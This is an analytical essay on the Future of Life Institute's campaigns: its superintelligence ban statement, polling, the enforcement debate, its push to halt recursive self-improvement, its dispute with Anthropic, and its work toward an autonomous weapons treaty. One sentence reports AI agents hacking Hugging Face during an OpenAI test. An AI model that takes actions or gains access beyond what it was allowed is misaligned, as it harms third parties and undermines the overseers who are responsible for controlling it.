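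Tegmark got 95 percent by counting everyone outside that 5 percent as an opponent of a race. But Bryson Gillette classed 16 percent of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, including those who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes. About 11 percent must therefore have chosen that answer, which arguably describes what AI companies do now better than "as quickly as possible" does. Another 16 percent were "ambiguous", and about 4 percent fell into none of Bryson Gillette's three groups.

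Answers to another question in the same poll cast more doubt on the 5 percent figure. Among the 15 percent of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do, 39 percent supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Those supporters alone make up about 6 percent of the sample (0.15 × 0.39). The two questions are not equivalent, because respondents could support several approaches, but the answers clearly depend on the wording. The safer claim is that opponents of developing superhuman AI under current conditions outnumber supporters by four to one.

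The 64 percent combines 30 percent who said "never" and about 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe. If it were, those 34 percent would join the 16 percent already in favour, making about half of the public. FLI has not said whether half would count as strong public buy-in, or who would measure it.

### Could anyone define or enforce the ban?

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismisses the statement as a futile and potentially dangerous attempt to halt technological progress. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a more detailed case when he debated Tegmark on Shapira's podcast.

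Ball began with the definition, because a ban needs a law that specifies what is banned. He imagined an AI system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up the rest of science and reasoned about law better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030, thought it would be good for humanity, and doubted that it would pose the dangers Tegmark feared. But a statute broad enough to cover superintelligence would probably ban that system too.

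Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Governments could list the harms that society will not accept and make companies show independent experts that the risk of each is low enough, as they already do for medicines and nuclear reactors. His example was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Regulators did not need a special rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs, he said, because clinical trials reveal side effects of every kind. (He also said that the drug had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies. In fact the US regulator refused to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 victims were born elsewhere, which suits his argument better.)

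This answer handles definitions well, but it changes the proposal. Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, and Tegmark did not object. Under such a regime, a company that satisfied the experts could build superintelligence whether or not the public wanted it, so the statement's second condition would no longer apply. Ball also doubted that licensing would work for something so general. Aviation regulators check particular parts against known standards, but an AI regulator would need very wide powers. He argued that industries threatened by AI would use those powers to block it, perhaps by demanding that no model cause job losses.

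Ball's further objection to the first condition was that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, and he thought the result might be a monopoly or a global government cartel, which would itself be dangerous. Tegmark had told Albergotti in 2023 that governments could treat such research like work on lethal viruses, which only secure laboratories may do, under close oversight. That would let the research continue, but under roughly the arrangement that worried Ball.

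Tegmark's best argument that limits could be enforced is that few companies make the chips for training the largest models, and the data centres are big enough to see from space. He also thought governments had a selfish reason to enforce limits, since the Chinese Communist Party would not want a Chinese company to build something that could overthrow it. But he admitted that the hardware requirements would shrink. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI as capable as GPT-4 must be possible with far less power than GPT-4 used. Controls on chips could therefore delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently.

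### From superintelligence to self-improvement

In March 2026 a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of shared principles meant to define the goals of an emerging "pro-human movement". FLI lists the declaration among its own projects. FLI's leaders used the same language that September, when they called on governments to stop a "race-to-replace" and build a "prohuman future". By then they were also asking for a halt to recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable AI systems), a more specific demand than a ban on superintelligence.

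The two demands are closely connected. Tegmark had argued in 2023 that once machines could do AI research better than people, enormous further improvements would follow very quickly. A government that stopped AI from improving itself would block what FLI considers the main route to superintelligence, without having to decide how intelligent an AI may be. It would still have to decide when ordinary help from AI becomes self-improvement, which is hard when AI already writes most of the code at some companies.

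FLI pressed the demand during the opening of the UN General Assembly. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) told governments to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release, and to hold executives criminally liable for significant harm their systems cause. He wanted companies that could not meet basic safety requirements shut out of national markets. He also said companies had "already lost control of their products". That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test.

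| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Aguirre's demands, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All AI labs | Nobody in particular | Every country |
| Would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | The most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
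| What would end it | The passing of time | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| Who would enforce it | The labs, or governments if they failed | Not specified | National governments |

Four days later, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use* (Brakel, 2026) called for limits on recursive self-improvement that would last until researchers had made it safe. Brakel, FLI's global director of policy, also urged countries to invest in hardware verification so that the United States and China could one day check each other's compliance with an agreement. In doing so, he admitted that the means of enforcing a worldwide ban still needed work.

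No government had adopted FLI's proposed prohibition by early December 2026. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September that AI must stay under human control, but a company can claim that it already follows that principle. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A prohibition that excluded the United States, home to most of the companies FLI wants to stop, would have limited effect.

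FLI's relations with those companies had worsened considerably since 2023, when it had thought they might welcome a pause, but it still dealt with them. In 2025, five leading companies answered the survey for its safety scorecard for the first time. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed on-site inspectors, which Brakel called an excellent first step, but he insisted that governments must not shield the companies from liability in return.

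Anthropic then became FLI's main target. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, Tegmark and Aguirre signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. More than 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so signing the statement does not imply support for FLI's ban.

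The same day, FLI published its own condemnation, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), in which Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". FLI contrasted this with the company's filing to investors, which disclosed that its AI, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the company's code. FLI also complained that Anthropic had abandoned promises to pause unsafe development. These are serious charges of inconsistency, but FLI gave no comparable account of other companies, so it did not show that Anthropic was the worst.

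Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement at once and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. Responding to Anthropic's safety critics in general, a spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson did not mention self-improvement or the abandoned promises. But Anthropic's strategy does explain why the two sides are so far apart, since it requires the company to stay among the leaders of a race that FLI wants to end.

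## What happened to its work on autonomous weapons?

Three days after condemning Anthropic, FLI published an equally angry statement about the United Nations. A CCW conference in Geneva had just ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Tegmark wanted governments to take the matter to another body. FLI had kept asking for such a treaty while it became better known for its demands about superintelligence.

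### From open letters to a policy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it launched a dedicated weapons campaign in August 2020, when it published a policy position, dated June, and a series of blog posts. *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) called for a legally binding treaty against weapons that identify, select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The proposal again exempted missile defences and systems that only help people make decisions. Jones doubted that the CCW would produce this treaty, because new law there requires unanimity. In the meantime, FLI would support national laws, political declarations and agreements in other forums.

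The Future of Life Institute's later *Autonomous Weapons Systems* proposes banning autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or operate beyond meaningful human control, and regulating all others. This differs from FLI's earlier call for an outright ban mostly in how it defines autonomous weapons. In 2020 FLI did not count weapons under meaningful human control as autonomous, so it had no others to regulate. The newer proposal is stricter in one respect, because it would ban autonomous weapons that target people even if humans could meaningfully control them.

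FLI also continued its publicity work. In December 2021 it released a sequel to *Slaughterbots*, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, whose premise is that the weapons in the first film now exist. FLI counts over 10 million views for the sequel, about a tenth of the original's total. Its July 2023 film *Artificial Escalation* shows the United States and China building AI into their nuclear weapons systems, with disastrous results. That scenario is closer to the danger Maas and colleagues considered greatest. In February 2024 FLI started a monthly newsletter on autonomous weapons and a database of those under development or on sale. It also wrote a guide for diplomats new to the subject, with a timeline of the talks and a summary of each state's position.

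FLI's own history lists nothing on autonomous weapons for more than two years between the sequel and the newsletter, a period that includes the pause letter. But Tegmark argued for a weapons ban and a pause together in a 2023 radio interview, Central Florida Public Media's *If AI gets too powerful, it could start making decisions*. The interviewer played a clip of General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, saying that American policy kept humans in the decision loop but that adversaries' policies might not. Tegmark replied that if the United States was going to hold itself to that standard, it should push for a ban that held everyone else to it.

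### The Vienna conference

Austria's foreign ministry convened a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, outside the deadlocked CCW. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that it drew more than 1,000 people, including officials from 144 countries. Three of FLI's leaders spoke, including Jaan Tallinn, who gave the keynote. However, the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists him under a Cambridge research centre he co-founded and does not mention FLI.

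Tallinn concentrated on weapons that target people. The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons* reports that he called them an existential threat to humanity and wanted a ban. His claim went far beyond what FLI had supported with evidence. Aguirre's cost estimate was for 100,000 deaths, and Maas and colleagues doubted that swarms would kill even a million people in the near term. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also thought companies' financial incentives to promote AI made the weapons harder to control. "Silicon Valley's incentives might not be aligned with the rest of humanity," he said, according to Fortune (2024).

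Aguirre called the CCW "a dead end" because states like Russia could block any meaningful measure there, and wanted the UN General Assembly to negotiate a new treaty. Javorsky sat on a panel about how the handling of autonomous weapons would shape humans' future relationship with technology, which is close to FLI's argument about setting a precedent. But the accounts by Klare, The Decoder and the campaign group Article 36 do not record any of the three linking the weapons to AGI. Aguirre had made that link for effective altruists, who, unlike the ministers in Vienna, needed persuading that autonomous weapons mattered.

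In his closing summary, the chair, Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg, found a "strong convergence" on the two-part approach that FLI also favoured, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that they cannot use lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate the rest. The summary also included Tallinn's main point, that "targeting people is the most pressing ethical issue", according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*. A final statement, quoted by Dawn, included a promise to work "with urgency" for an international legal instrument.

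The participants did not agree on how to get a treaty. Klare reports that most of the states represented, including Brazil, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan, supported the kind of treaty negotiations Aguirre wanted. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States thought the CCW was still the right forum. The British and American governments also preferred voluntary limits to binding ones, and the CCW was the forum least likely to produce a binding treaty.

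### New York, and back to Geneva

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly called for two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were open to every UN member, as well as to scientists, companies and campaigners. At least 96 states took part and most strongly supported a treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). But the resolution, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, limited the talks to improving "understanding of the issues" in support of the expert group in Geneva, with no mandate to negotiate. FLI's contribution included an evening reception at Nigeria House, which it organised with Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Costa Rica.

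FLI returned to the same building on 23 September 2026 in a more prominent role, cosponsoring a forum with six governments (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines), the Red Cross, the UN's human rights office and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the speakers wanted the CCW to open negotiations that November. Earlier in September, more than 70 states had said they were ready to begin. Nigeria's defence minister, General Christopher Musa, said the rules would have to assure governments that restraint would not undermine their security.

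Anna Hehir, FLI's Head of Military AI Governance, said states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text". She was probably referring to the report that the CCW's expert group had adopted that month. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described that report as heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for rules on these weapons. Both descriptions can be true, because groups that need consensus often reach it by removing whatever a member objects to.

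So FLI was again putting its hopes in a process that Aguirre had called a dead end two years earlier. It had reason to try, because the UN Secretary-General had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and a CCW treaty would have had the consent of the major military powers, which a treaty made elsewhere might lack.

### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision by objecting. The others cannot outvote it, so they have to change the text until it withdraws its objection. This gives a great advantage to a state that would be happy with no agreement, because it can wait while the states that want a treaty make concessions to get one.

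The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 followed this pattern closely. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations beforehand, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On the first day Russia blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates carried on informally. Løvold reports that a clear majority supported a binding protocol at the start of the week, and describes how the text then changed:

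| Stage | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborating" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

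Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. A group of government experts will work on the instrument and report back in 2028. Nobody has settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. The experts must agree on it by consensus, so any state can block it again.

Russia was one of several countries that resisted binding rules. The United States had proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document that was only partly binding. Germany, which had supported treaty negotiations in Vienna, now backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding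 protocol. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving without an agreement.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. Tegmark called it "an empty agreement". His description was more accurate, because the agreement doesn't commit states to any particular limit on any weapon.

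### Could the General Assembly do better?

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark urged the frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He did not name the assembly, but Aguirre had already proposed the UN General Assembly. Its 193 members decide by vote, with a two-thirds majority required for important questions, and no state has a veto. It could call a conference to negotiate a treaty, and that conference could adopt a text by vote and open it for signature even if Russia objected.

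States used this route for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, for which FLI gathered support from 3,700 scientists. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and Russia and the United States could likewise ignore one on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would also fall short of what FLI wanted in 2020, when Jones hoped for a ban that included "a critical mass of countries leading the development of artificial intelligence".

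The ban on biological weapons, FLI's favourite precedent, is not much help here. In a 2023 interview Tegmark attributed its success to agreement among "the major military powers of the world", and a General Assembly treaty would probably begin without several of them. The treaty might still discourage smaller states from making or buying the weapons, which Aguirre considered a far greater risk than terrorists. But if a superpower mass-produced cheap killer drones, as Tegmark had feared in 2018, many would probably reach other countries anyway.

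### Was the 2015 forecast right?

In its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, FLI forecast that deploying them would be feasible within years. By the letter's definition, one such weapon arguably existed already. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Harpy could find and destroy radars whose exact positions were unknown before launch. It was the main weapon of its kind in service until about 2015.

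The forecast was more informative about weapons that target people. In 2020 Jones wrote that, as far as FLI knew, every system then used in drone warfare needed a human in the loop. FLI now says armies have used autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite at least 24 models of loitering munition from 16 countries, and say the specifications of more than a dozen suggest they can pick out and attack individual people. One is the Turkish Kargu-2, which fighters used in Libya.

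It is hard to show that a weapon selected its own target. From the ground, a drone that an operator guides to its target looks much the same as one that found the target itself. In 2023 Tegmark was still citing Turkish drones as fully autonomous, although he had admitted a year earlier that their targeting method was secret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that weapons in Ukraine have already made lethal decisions without direct human involvement, but warn that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

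According to ABC News, even activists were saying by November 2026 that such drones had been used in select instances but not widely deployed. Tegmark made a stronger claim that month, saying that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors", but he gave no examples.

The forecast about feasibility has therefore held up well, and the arms race that the signatories feared seems to have begun. China and Russia plan to start automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Autonomous weapons have not yet become the cheap Kalashnikovs that the signatories predicted in their letter, but they gave no date for that prediction.

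### How much of FLI's effort goes to weapons?

FLI's income rose sharply in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million. That is more than 66 times Musk's 2015 gift, though the cryptocurrency was volatile, so its valuation may differ from the cash FLI could get for it. Neither the size of the gift nor FLI's headcount of more than 35 shows how it divides its spending between weapons and superintelligence.

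None of the grant programmes listed in FLI's history is specifically for autonomous weapons. The history describes the 2018 programme as work on safe AGI and the $25 million programme of 2021 as work on existential risks in general. The grant programmes may understate FLI's weapons work, which is mostly lobbying and events and so depends more on staff than on grants to researchers.

Javorsky, who once led FLI's weapons advocacy, had become director of its Futures programme by the time she spoke in Vienna. That programme is about the benefits people might get from new technology. But FLI did not stop working on weapons, since it now has a Head of Military AI Governance, a title that covers more than autonomous weapons.

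Superintelligence and the wider "pro-human" campaign are much more prominent on FLI's website than autonomous weapons. In November 2026 its menu featured four recent projects, none of them about weapons: the Pro-Human Assembly, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a campaign called Protect What's Human, and the scorecard of AI companies' safety. FLI's news was more evenly split between the two subjects. On 28 September it published both its report on the New York forum and Brakel's call to limit recursive self-improvement.

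Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the wider field wrongly gives autonomous weapons less attention than superintelligent AI. They consider the weapons the nearer danger because the threat depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They cite FLI among those raising general concerns about AI in 2023, but they also cite its earlier letter against autonomous weapons, so FLI is an awkward example of the neglect they describe.

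They worry mainly that replacing soldiers with machines makes wars politically easier to start. Aguirre had made a similar point, but they go further, arguing that governments would start more wars even if the weapons obeyed military ethics and killed no more civilians than human soldiers do, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. Small clashes between major powers could also grow into large ones. Better technology makes this problem worse. They would like a ban on weapons that kill without direct human involvement, but think the time for a complete ban is passing. They recommend that armies keep a significant human presence on the battlefield and disclose how autonomous their weapons are.

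Aguirre had already ranked a treaty on powerful AI above a weapons treaty, which suggests one reason for the shift. If superintelligence could kill everyone, it may deserve more attention than autonomous weapons even if it is further off. The argument for putting weapons first because they are nearer has also weakened since 2024, as AI has advanced so quickly that superintelligence no longer seems safely distant.

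Simmons-Edler and colleagues unintentionally give another answer when they argue that controls on computer chips would not stop autonomous weapons. The V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a processor capable of about 100 trillion operations a second. The threshold for American export controls was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. By contrast, few companies make the chips for training the largest AI models, as Tegmark had pointed out. Governments may therefore find it easier, for now, to enforce limits on superintelligence than on small drones. That would be a reason for FLI to put more effort into superintelligence, even if drones will do harm sooner.
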